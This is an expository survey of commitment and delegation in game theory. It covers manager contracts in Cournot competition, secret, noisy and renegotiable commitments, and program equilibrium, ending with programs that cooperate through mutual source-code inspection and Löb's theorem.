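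This simple bonus doesn't make the outcome unique, because the ordinary Cournot outcome is also an equilibrium between the managers. At that outcome, both are below their targets and still want more profit. Both managers would earn more if each produced 1/8. For 1/8 each to be the only outcome, either the managers must settle on the equilibrium they both prefer or the contracts must contain more detailed terms.

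Polo and Tedeschi explain in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* that the linear contracts can't change how strongly a manager reacts to the rival's output. Changing the weight on profit shifts the manager's best response by the same amount at every rival quantity, but the manager still cuts production by half a unit for each extra unit the rival produces. An owner facing such a manager therefore gains by expanding whenever both firms produce the same quantity below 1/5. To keep both firms at 1/8, each owner would have to expect the rival to match an expansion unit for unit.

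Polo and Tedeschi show that owners can change this reaction by making pay depend on the rival's profit as well. Consider a manager whose bonus is twice the firm's own profit, minus its revenue, minus three times the rival's profit. Working through the algebra, the manager does best by producing exactly as much as the rival. The rival's owner then knows that producing *q* will lead to a total of 2*q*, and earns

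q × (1/2 − 2q),

which is largest at q = 1/8 and gives a profit of 1/32. The contract looks hostile, since it rewards the manager for the rival's losses, but it supports the same outcome as a cartel.

If both owners use this contract, any equal pair of quantities is an equilibrium between the managers, not just 1/8 each. A nonlinear contract can make 1/8 each the only equilibrium. Suppose each owner cuts its manager's pay unless the manager produces the rival's quantity plus the square of the difference between that quantity and 1/8. Neither firm can then produce less than the other, so they must produce the same amount. The squared term must therefore be zero, so each firm produces 1/8. Each owner still does best when its own firm produces 1/8, because any other quantity lowers its profit given the rival manager's response.

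Contracts this flexible can also support bad outcomes. Polo and Tedeschi prove a folk theorem for two principal-delegate pairs, showing that contracts that depend on both delegates' actions can support every individually rational outcome, including inefficient ones. The owners could end up earning less than 1/50 each. Allowing only linear contracts gave a single prediction, but with more flexible contracts cooperation is possible and not guaranteed.

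The more elaborate contracts also have practical drawbacks. Fershtman and Judd left the rival's results out of their managers' pay partly because a firm knows its own profits and sales much better than a competitor's. They also note that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal, because the obvious purpose would be collusion. Merzoni criticises target contracts because they pay a manager the same for a wide range of actions. If production takes effort that the owner can't observe, a manager on flat pay may choose whatever takes the least effort. Merzoni concludes that the result would not hold in that case.

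*Observable Contracts as Commitments* (Katz, 2006) instead lets contracts depend on one another. This yields a folk theorem that holds even when delegates take hidden actions, and in one of the paper's examples, interdependent contracts support outcomes that independent ones cannot. Interdependent contracts work like the flexible lawyers in the divorce example and, like every contract in this section, must be visible and lasting.

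## Does a commitment still work if it is hidden, misread or reversible?

The sales bonus in the Cournot game worked because the rival manager saw the contract and cut production. But Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that outsiders can't see the contracts in most real transactions, which casts doubt on models that assume they can. Even a visible commitment may fail if the other side misreads it or expects its maker to change it later.

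### Secret contracts

If both managers are paid for profit alone, an owner who secretly adds a sales bonus only loses profit, because the rival can't react to it. The secret instruction to produce 1/4 fails for the same reason.

Secrecy also undermines the equilibrium in which both owners offer sales bonuses, each firm produces 1/5 and each owner earns 0.02. If owner 1 secretly switches to rewarding profit alone, its manager produces 3/20 and the owner earns 0.0225. Owner 2 has the same incentive. Only the ordinary Cournot outcome leaves neither owner with a profitable secret change, so secrecy raises each owner's profit from 0.02 to 1/36 (about 0.028). But it also removes the gains from cooperative contracts. If target contracts hold each firm's output to 1/8, each owner earns 1/32 (about 0.031), but an owner who secretly rewards profit alone earns 9/256 (about 0.035), so the cartel breaks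 down.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a general version of this result. The other side can't react to a secret contract, so a principal does best with one that makes the delegate choose the principal's best response. The Nash equilibrium outcomes are therefore the same with and without delegates. The proof assumes that principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating a delegate.

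Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms that a principal adopts only to motivate a delegate or share risk may then also commit the delegate. For example, a firm might pay sales commissions because it can't observe how hard its manager works. A rival who knows such commissions are standard can expect aggressive selling without reading the contract.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1993) also describes cases where secret delegation helps, even though the players could play the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the players interact repeatedly, how likely the other side is to observe the delegation, and whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or direct instructions.

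### Why secrecy spares some threats

In the Cournot game, a manager with a distorted contract produces the distorted quantity, and the owner bears the cost. When players move in turn, however, a contract can prescribe a reaction to a move that the other player never makes. If this threat deters the move, it doesn't reduce the principal's payoff, so the principal has no reason to secretly remove it.

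Koçkesen and Ok illustrate this with a bargaining game. A proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, or a high offer, which gives the proposer 1 and the responder 5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get 0. A responder playing in person would accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it.

Suppose the responder can now hire a delegate at a total cost below 4. The proposer sees whether it faces a delegate but can't see the contract. A tough contract pays the delegate only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays only for accepting an offer. If the proposer thinks the contract is tough with probability 4/5, a low offer earns it 5 × 1/5 = 1 on average, the same as a high offer. If it thinks the probability is higher, the high offer is better. So in one equilibrium, the responder hires a delegate on a tough contract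 and receives the high offer. The responder would gain nothing by secretly switching to a weak contract, because the delegate would accept a high offer for the same pay under either one.

In another equilibrium the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any delegate had a weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok find that assumption unreasonable, since a responder has no reason to pay a delegate to do what it would do itself. The proposer should therefore infer from the hiring that the contract is tough. This inference holds only if the proposer treats an unexpected delegate as part of a plan. If the proposer treats it as a mistake, the equilibrium without delegation remains possible. They defend the first reading because hiring someone takes time and effort, but acknowledge that experiments would have to test it.

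Their theorem covers finite games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. If delegation is cheap enough, a player can use it to reach any Nash equilibrium payoff better than its subgame-perfect payoff, as long as the other player's strategy is optimal at every point in the game. In a version of the Stackelberg game with finitely many quantities, the follower could secretly give its delegate an incentive to flood the market if the leader produces anything. The leader sees that there is a delegate but not what its incentives are, and may produce nothing, which leaves the follower with the monopoly profit.

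A secret contract can't support a promise in the same way, because a promise that works has to be carried out. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, the second player could claim that its delegate will reward cooperation, but would gain by secretly telling the delegate to defect. The first player anticipates this and defects.

Secret threats can still help both players. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (Koçkesen, 2007) extends the analysis to games where both players can sign contracts. In these games, any Nash outcome of the original sequential game that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome.

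An investor can keep some money, which leaves the investor and a partner with 1 each, or invest it. If the investor invests, the partner can share the proceeds, which gives each of them 3, or take everything, which gives the partner 4 and the investor 0. The investor can respond to a loss by suing, which leaves both with −1. Suing leaves the investor worse off than accepting the loss, so the partner would take everything, and the investor therefore keeps the money. Now suppose a lawyer decides whether to sue. If the partner expects the lawyer's contract to reward suing, the partner shares and both get 3. The lawyer never has to sue, so the investor gains nothing by secretly changing the contract.

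### When the follower may misread the commitment

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considers a leader whose move the follower observes with slight error. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, with the leader choosing the row. Each player can choose the Stackelberg action S or the Cournot action C.

| | S | C |
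|---|---|---|
| **S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader. If they choose simultaneously, C strictly dominates S for the leader, so both choose C and each get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader chooses S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower receives a signal that is correct 99% of the time. Bagwell's argument against a leader who always plays S runs as follows:

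1. In an equilibrium where the leader always plays S, the follower knows this before receiving the signal.
2. If the signal then indicates C, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong, and plays S anyway.
3. The leader's move therefore has no effect on the follower, and the leader would gain by playing C, which yields 6 instead of 5.

So this can't be an equilibrium. However small the chance of error, the only equilibrium in pure strategies is for the leader always to play C and the follower to ignore the signal and play C too. The leader won't switch to S, because that would lower the leader's payoff from 4 to 3. If the signal is never wrong, step 2 fails, because a signal of C would prove that the leader had played C.

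Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. Let ε be the probability of a wrong signal. There is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower plays S whenever the signal indicates S, and when it indicates C, plays S with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

With ε = 0.01, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C could mean that the leader played C and the signal was right, or that the leader played S and the signal was wrong. Each case has probability 0.01 × 0.99, so the follower is indifferent between its actions and can play S with probability 0.49. At that probability, either action earns the leader about 4.99, so the leader is indifferent too. The leader keeps almost all of the advantage of commitment because occasionally playing C gives the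 follower a reason to pay attention to the signal.

Turocy's calculations show that when the signal is at least 75% accurate, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with high probability. But there is a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely plays S, so equilibrium analysis alone doesn't determine whether commitment survives. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, instead compare processes of learning and evolution. All but one of the processes they analyse can lead to the Cournot outcome, which is typically the only long-run outcome even as the noise vanishes.

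Laboratory subjects did better than most of those processes would suggest. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, paid students to play a game with the same equilibrium probabilities, changing partners every round. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Followers mostly trusted the signal, answering with C in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated S, and leaders learned to rely on this.

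Commitment faces a similar problem if observing the leader costs something. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not see the leader's move. A follower who is certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look, so the leader can deviate unseen. Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that real followers are never completely certain, so they would pay at least a little to find out.

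Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also consider a follower who sees the leader's move perfectly with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. In their example, a leader who commits to a high output gets 7 if the follower accommodates. If a follower who sees nothing expects this commitment and accommodates, the leader could secretly produce the Cournot quantity instead. That would earn 10 if the follower sees nothing, but only 6 if the follower sees the change and responds. Commitment therefore holds if

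7 ≥ 6p + 10(1 − p),

or *p* ≥ 3/4, without any mixing. A follower who might see nothing is less of a threat to commitment here than one who always receives a slightly unreliable signal, because a signal that is never wrong overrides what the follower expected.

Commitment can also survive noise in larger games, despite Bagwell's two-player result. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, except for special payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise remains approximately achievable when the noise is small. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower can pay for a more precise signal, and a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment.

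### When the principal can renegotiate

The tough delegate in the bargaining game loses its effect if the responder can change the contract after a low offer. Rejecting the offer would give the responder nothing, while accepting it would bring in 1. The responder can therefore pay the delegate slightly more than the original fee to accept, and both gain. The proposer foresees this and makes the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that if principal and delegate have the same information and can renegotiate freely at any point, delegation has no commitment power in their setting, whether or not the contract is secret. The threat survives if renegotiation costs at least 1, because that uses up everything the responder and delegate could gain by accepting the low offer.

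A principal's ignorance can also protect a contract. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) studies a similar bargaining game in which the responder gets 1 from accepting a low offer and 2 from accepting a high one. The responder's delegate collects this payoff and owes the responder 2 after accepting an offer, or 0.5 after rejecting it. The delegate would lose 1 by accepting a low offer but only 0.5 by rejecting it, so it rejects. It accepts a high offer because it then breaks even.

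After a low offer, the delegate would like to renegotiate and pay the responder, say, 0.8 for permission to accept. But the responder can't see which offer the proposer made, and suspects that the delegate has received a high offer and wants to keep more of it. So the responder refuses any payment below 2, which the delegate can't afford after a low offer. The original threat stands, and the proposer makes the high offer.

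This protection depends on the payoffs. In another game from Gerratana and Koçkesen, the delegate would lose 2 by carrying out the threat. The delegate can instead offer a new contract that guarantees the principal 2.5. The principal accepts without needing to know what the other player did, because the original contract would have yielded only 2. Under the new contract, the delegate can abandon the threat and lose only 1.5, so the threat is not credible.

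A commitment can survive renegotiation before play if the other side learns the final terms in time. Merzoni studies Cournot competition between firms whose owners delegate to managers. The owners can renegotiate their observable contracts until the managers begin to compete, when the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the set of equilibria becomes much larger. The owners can coordinate on any market outcome that gives each at least the profit from strategic delegation without renegotiation. They fall back on that delegation outcome if cooperation fails. In the numerical example, owners who divide profits equally could each earn anything from 1/50 to 1/32.

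A contract can also let each party withdraw by paying a penalty. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose such contracts for automated negotiation, where fully binding agreements can't adapt to later events. As with Schelling's penalty for swerving in Chicken, the commitment remains credible only while the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it.

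### What inspection must establish about software

Publishing a program works as a commitment only if the rival knows that this program will choose the firm's quantity. Suppose firm 1 publishes a program that produces the Stackelberg leader's quantity, 1/4, and the rival believes it. Firm 1 would earn 1/32 by running that program, but it can earn 9/256 by running one that produces 3/16 instead. A rival who foresees the switch will ignore the published program, and both firms will produce 1/6.

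People sometimes falsely claim to have delegated a decision to another person. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which a proposer could let a third party decide how to divide some money, but the responder couldn't verify who had decided. Proposers made significant use of "false delegation", deciding themselves while claiming to have delegated.

Comparing the published code with the code on the firm's machine would show whether the firm had swapped the program for another. But the firm could still change the quantity by editing a settings file that the program reads, or by having an employee override the output. Inspection therefore has to cover everything that can change the action, including the program's inputs and whatever carries out its output.

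The program must also stay in place until it acts, because the firm could replace it after it has been checked. The firm could make replacement impossible, or deposit money that it loses if an inspector detects a change. In this example, replacing the program gains the firm 9/256 − 1/32 = 1/256, so a deposit above 1/256 would be enough if detection were certain. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed 1/128.

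Finally, the rival must be able to predict what the program will do. This is easy if the code always returns 1/4. If the policy is a large neural network, an inspector may have every weight and still need tests to predict its behaviour. Tests that are sometimes wrong create the problem Bagwell described, because a rival who is sure of the firm's policy will dismiss a conflicting result as an error. Proofs about the program's behaviour avoid this problem if a completed proof is never wrong, even if inspectors can't always complete one.

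Inspection usually reveals only part of a policy. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies security games where an attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* argues that no game can have perfectly observable strategies, because players could always find a new way to condition their behaviour on the strategies already available. In the divorce example, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign cooperation or aggression to the other spouse's four options, and most of these responses are not among the options available. Adding them would create still more policies to respond to. Coarser observation avoids this problem. For example, a flexible lawyer only needs to know whether the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer.

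## What outcomes become possible when submitted programs can read each other?

Programs can read each other in full because they cover only some of the possible ways of responding. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes players as programs, each with a finite text. All finite texts fit on a single numbered list, and any program on the list can take any other as input. Most ways of responding have no program.

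In a *program game*, each principal submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns an action. A Nash equilibrium of this meta-game is a *program equilibrium*. The model assumes that the code a program receives is the code that runs.

Programs also have to finish. If each program chooses its move by simulating the other, neither stops. Rubinstein therefore gives each player a default action in case its program never answers, and other authors impose a time limit or ban loops. A program can also avoid the problem by comparing the other program's text with its own instead of running it.

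### A program that cooperates only with its copy

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (J. V. Howard, 1988) describes a program called MIRROR, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. (Nigel Howard, who wrote about metagames, is a different author.) R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

Such a program can't store its whole text for comparison, because it would have to be longer than itself. Howard solves this by writing the program in two parts. The first contains the instructions, and the second is a copy of the first in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's first part matches the quoted text, and that the rest of the opponent's program is the same text in quotation marks. Only an identical program passes both checks. Howard's version in BASIC takes 37 lines.

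Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) made this idea into a general theory. Its program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies earn 3 each. If one principal submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the deviating principal gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. This is the same deterrent as with two flexible lawyers. Neither principal can gain by deviating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

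Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because "always defect" ignores the other program's code, so no program can earn more than 1 against it. The exact-copy program earns that 1, but it isn't the best choice against every program. Suppose the other program cooperates only with the exact text of "always defect". Then "always defect" earns 4 and the exact-copy program earns 1. In the divorce example, the flexible lawyer was never worse than the alternatives, but only because the menu had no option like this.

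Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors all play each other once. With the payoffs used here, each defector earns 9 × 1 = 9, and each copy of MIRROR earns 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17. If nearly everyone uses MIRROR, a few newcomers with different code will do worse than the rest.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz shows that the same method works in any game with finitely many actions. The payoffs that principals can get in a program equilibrium are exactly the individually rational payoffs that they can produce by randomising independently. With two principals, the construction is as follows:

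1. Choose a strategy for each principal, possibly a mixed one, so that both get at least their minimax payoffs.
2. Have both principals submit the same program, which checks whether the other program has the same text. If it does, the program plays the chosen strategy for the principal it represents.
3. If the texts differ, the program plays the minimax strategy against the other principal.
4. A principal that submits a different program then gets at most its minimax payoff, so it can't gain by deviating.

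In a Cournot game with a finite list of quantities, both firms could submit a program that produces 1/8 against a copy of itself and 1/2 against any other program. Two copies earn 1/32 each, while a firm that submits a different program can't make a profit. Producing 1/2 would also cost the punishing firm money, but that firm can't withdraw its program after submitting it.

No program equilibrium between two principals can give either one less than its minimax payoff, because each can submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays a fixed mixed strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, one such strategy guarantees the minimax payoff even against an opponent who knows the strategy. This is why Tennenholtz lets programs return probabilities instead of definite actions. In the earlier matching pennies example, a player who reveals a plan to toss a coin does better than one who reveals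 a definite action.

Independent randomisation can't produce every useful agreement, however. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each fight for a prize or relinquish it:

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minimax payoff is 2. If a shared coin flip decided who fights, each would average 5. If instead each program independently fights with probability *p*, each player averages

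2p² + 10p(1 − p),

which is largest at *p* = 5/8 and equals 3⅛. Both players then fight 39% of the time, and 14% of the time both relinquish and the prize goes to nobody.

### Making "I will if you will" definite

Kalai and colleagues obtain the missing outcomes with the more abstract model behind the divorce example. Each player chooses a *commitment device*, such as a lawyer or a program. Each device responds to the other device rather than to that device's action, so "I will if you will" leads to a definite outcome.

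They call a set of devices *voluntary* if both players can still play the original game without committing. For each action, a player must have a "neutral" device that plays it whatever the other player chooses, and the other player's devices must be unable to tell these neutral devices apart. In the divorce example, cooperating and defecting in person are neutral, and a flexible lawyer is aggressive towards both. This privacy protects players whose devices can't randomise. In matching pennies, a player can secretly toss a coin to choose between the neutral devices for heads and tails, and the opponent's device can't respond to the result.

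The *commitment folk theorem* establishes that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single voluntary set of devices whose equilibria produce all individually rational payoffs, including those that require correlated actions. The proof uses a lottery that the players control jointly. Each device contains a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices contain the same plan, they add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, each device plays its fallback action.

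In the prize game, suppose both players name a plan in which player 1 fights alone if the remainder is below 1/2, and player 2 fights alone otherwise. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so player 1 gets the prize. If one player chooses its number uniformly at random, the remainder is uniformly distributed whatever number the other chooses, so neither player can influence the odds. Both make fighting their fallback, so a player who names a different plan gets at most 2, compared with an average of 5 for sticking to the plan.

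A legal contract could work similarly. Kalai and colleagues imagine two people who each want something indivisible, such as custody of a child. Each submits a sealed number, either 1 or 2, and the contract gives custody to one of them if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. Either person can guarantee even odds by choosing at random, so they don't need a mediator to toss a coin.

### Contracts that refer to contracts

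Celik and Peters point out in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that in most models of this kind, the modeller avoids infinite regress by restricting the contracts players can choose. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2009) object to choosing a set of contracts simply because it supports the desired outcome.

Their example is an American state that exempts residents of another state from income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" law. The other state can't grant an unconditional exemption, because the first would have no reason to offer one in return. It needs a law like the first state's, so the definition of a reciprocal law refers to itself. A modeller could add "reciprocal law" to the menu as a special option, but would need more options for every new kind of agreement.

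Peters and Szentes instead let players use any contract they can write in a formal language that includes arithmetic. They give every text a unique number, called its Gödel code, and let each contract's instructions depend on the codes of the other contracts. A contract can then refer to its own code using a method like Howard's quotation trick. Two different contracts can also refer to each other, so one state can grant a full exemption while the other grants a partial one.

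Their contracts can narrow a player's choice without reducing it to one action. They prove that, when nobody has private information and players don't randomise, a combination of actions is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff, calculated without randomising. Players can guarantee this payoff by signing a contract that leaves all their options open. The theorem covers any number of players, and the same contract language works for every game.

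### When players have private information

Sometimes the best joint action depends on something only one player knows. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. One player lives at the first place and another at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is where they live. They can dig it up only by going to the right place together, but they can't communicate. Their best plan without commitment devices succeeds two-thirds of the time.

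Now suppose each player can choose a "stubborn" device, which stays home, or a "flexible" one. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it, because the choice of device reveals what they know.

Players may also have reasons to misrepresent their private information. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, proves that conditional commitments can support any feasible payoffs from an agreement that is *interim individually rational* and *incentive compatible*. The first condition means that each player, whatever their private information, expects at least the payoff the others could hold them to. The second means that no player would gain if the agreement treated them as if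 they had different information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, remove the second condition with devices that disclose verifiable information only to suitable counterparts. Their example is a dispute over territory; the numbers here are illustrative. The territory is worth 1, and country 1 proposes a split. If country 2 rejects it, they fight, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. War is therefore worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one.

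Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak. If it offers 0.7, country 2 accepts either way and country 1 keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.3, only a weak country 2 accepts. Country 1 then gets 0.7 half the time and 0.1 from war the other half, for an average of 0.4. So it makes the low offer, and half the time the countries fight and waste 0.2 between them.

A strong country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 0.7 and attack the weak point. If that attack lowers country 2's payoff by another 0.2, country 2 is better off refusing inspection and fighting.

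A conditional device lets country 2 admit the inspectors only if country 1's device commits to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.75 to a strong country or 0.35 to a weak one. Country 2 accepts in both cases and gets 0.05 more than before, while country 1's average rises from 0.4 to 0.45. If country 2 refuses inspection, country 1's device offers nothing and the countries fight, so even a weak country 2 prefers to be inspected. This agreement isn't incentive compatible, because a weak country would rather receive the strong country's share, but it can't claim that share when the inspectors can see that it is weak.

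DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every feasible, interim individually rational payoff, including every one that is *ex post efficient*, meaning that no alternative would be better for everyone even if all the private information were known. The devices share information only with counterparts that use the agreed device, so a player who deviates is punished without learning the others' private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that the contracts of Peters and Szentes support fewer outcomes because they disclose information unconditionally, which a deviating player can exploit.

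Conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. If inspectors could verify country 2's strength without finding the weak point, a strong country would let them in. Country 1 would then infer that a country refusing inspection was weak.

### Fragile matching and bad agreements

Exact-copy programs are fragile. Howard notes that adding a few spaces to MIRROR, and changing its quoted text to match, produces a program that recognises its own copies but not copies of MIRROR. If one principal submits MIRROR and the other submits the altered version, both programs defect and each principal gets 1, although both wanted to cooperate. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutines that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ elsewhere, but the subroutines would still have to match exactly.

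Ideally, a program would check whether another program behaves as it does. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) point out in *Program equilibrium* that no general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. The formal language of Peters and Szentes can express the condition "cooperate if the other contract describes the same function", but no program can always check it. Nakayama instead defines a "kinship-recognizing" program that cooperates with a limited class of similar programs. Other programs rely on proofs or simulations.

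Fragility matters less if the principals can talk before submitting their programs. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with many standard contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The buyer and seller would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but they can agree on one in conversation even if nothing they say is binding. Principals could likewise agree to submit the same file. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the more basic objection that revealing source code may be impractical.

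Even if matching works, the folk theorem supports bad agreements as readily as good ones, and it doesn't determine which one the principals will reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both principals submit the same program, which defects if the two programs' texts differ. If the texts match, it always cooperates when playing for principal 1 but cooperates only 40% of the time when playing for principal 2. Principal 1 averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and principal 2 averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. Principal 1 has no reason to deviate, because a different program would earn at most 1. It is also an equilibrium for both principals to submit a program that cooperates with its copy only 10% of the time, which gives each of them 1.2.

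An agreement that is good for the principals can harm others. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2009) describes two firms that produce similar goods at no cost. A customer is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first kind values firm 1's product at 8 and firm 2's at 5, while the second values firm 1's at 6 and firm 2's at 9. The firms would jointly earn the most by selling firm 1's product to the first kind for 8 and firm 2's to the second for 9. Without conditional contracts, firm 1 could break this arrangement by charging 5 and selling to both kinds, which would raise its average profit from 4 to 5.

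Szentes shows that contracts that refer to each other can prevent this. Each firm commits to the high price if its rival has signed the matching contract, and to a price of 1 if it hasn't. A firm that deviates can earn at most 2 on average, so both charge the high prices and the customer pays the most they would be willing to pay for the product. Szentes concludes that in some markets the law should prohibit contracts from depending on other contracts.

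## How can programs cooperate with programs that are not copies of themselves?

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A more flexible program would base its choice on what the other program will do. It can't always work this out, but it can cooperate when it establishes that the other program will cooperate, and defect otherwise. To find out, it can try to prove what the other program will do, or run the other program and see.

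Researchers call programs that can cooperate with programs other than their own copies "robust". In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described robustness as an intuitive idea that papers usually don't formalise. It is unclear, for example, how harshly a program should treat an opponent that defects 5% of the time.

### Cooperating because of a proof

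Barasz and colleagues propose a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. They call it FairBot, but later papers call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs can be coded as numbers, so these axioms also allow proofs about what programs do.

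As long as the axioms prove only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If it meets a program that always cooperates, it finds a simple proof of this, and both cooperate. Two DupocBots also cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that, of about 100 computer science students and faculty asked about this case, around 95% wrongly predicted that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

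The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P itself. A reliable system therefore cannot prove this statement for every P, even though the statement only means that the system's own proofs are reliable. If it could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

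The argument for two DupocBots, which may have different texts, runs as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1.
2. Program 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, and program 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each half. So if there is a proof of "A and B", both programs cooperate, which makes "A and B" true.
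4. Step 3 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, and Critch and colleagues outline how this works here. Logicians can construct a sentence S that reads, "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." If S had a proof, the system could verify that proof and combine it with S to prove that both programs cooperate. The programs would find this second proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is S itself, so this reasoning proves S, and both programs do cooperate.

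The same reasoning doesn't show that two DupocBots defect, because they don't act on proofs of defection. CupodBot does act on them, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When two CupodBots can search through long enough proofs, each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though CupodBot seems more cooperative than DupocBot, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

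Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might behave in similar ways. If two organisations have inspected each other thoroughly, and each has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, then signing a statement that predicts their cooperation could bring it about, even if the statement isn't a contract. But organisations that cooperate only because they can't predict each other's defection could start defecting once they become transparent. This is only an analogy, because the theorems are about programs that search for formal proofs.

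Two DupocBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that the bots can also use different proof systems, as long as both systems include a common core in which the argument above works. The systems may even contradict each other outside that core.

### When proofs must be short

Barasz and colleagues define DupocBot to consider proofs of any length, so an actual program could search forever. A practical version considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. If the limit is too low, the program can't prove even obvious facts. For example, with *k* = 10, CupodBot can't prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters would be more than enough for that proof.

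Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let P(*k*) be a statement about programs with proof-length limit *k*, such as "two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show that, for all large *k*, a proof of P(*k*) within a certain length would make P(*k*) true. If the permitted length grows fast enough as *k* increases, the system can prove P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. For DupocBot the permitted length is *k* itself, which grows fast enough. Two DupocBots with a sufficiently high limit therefore cooperate, although the theorem doesn't specify how high the limit must be.

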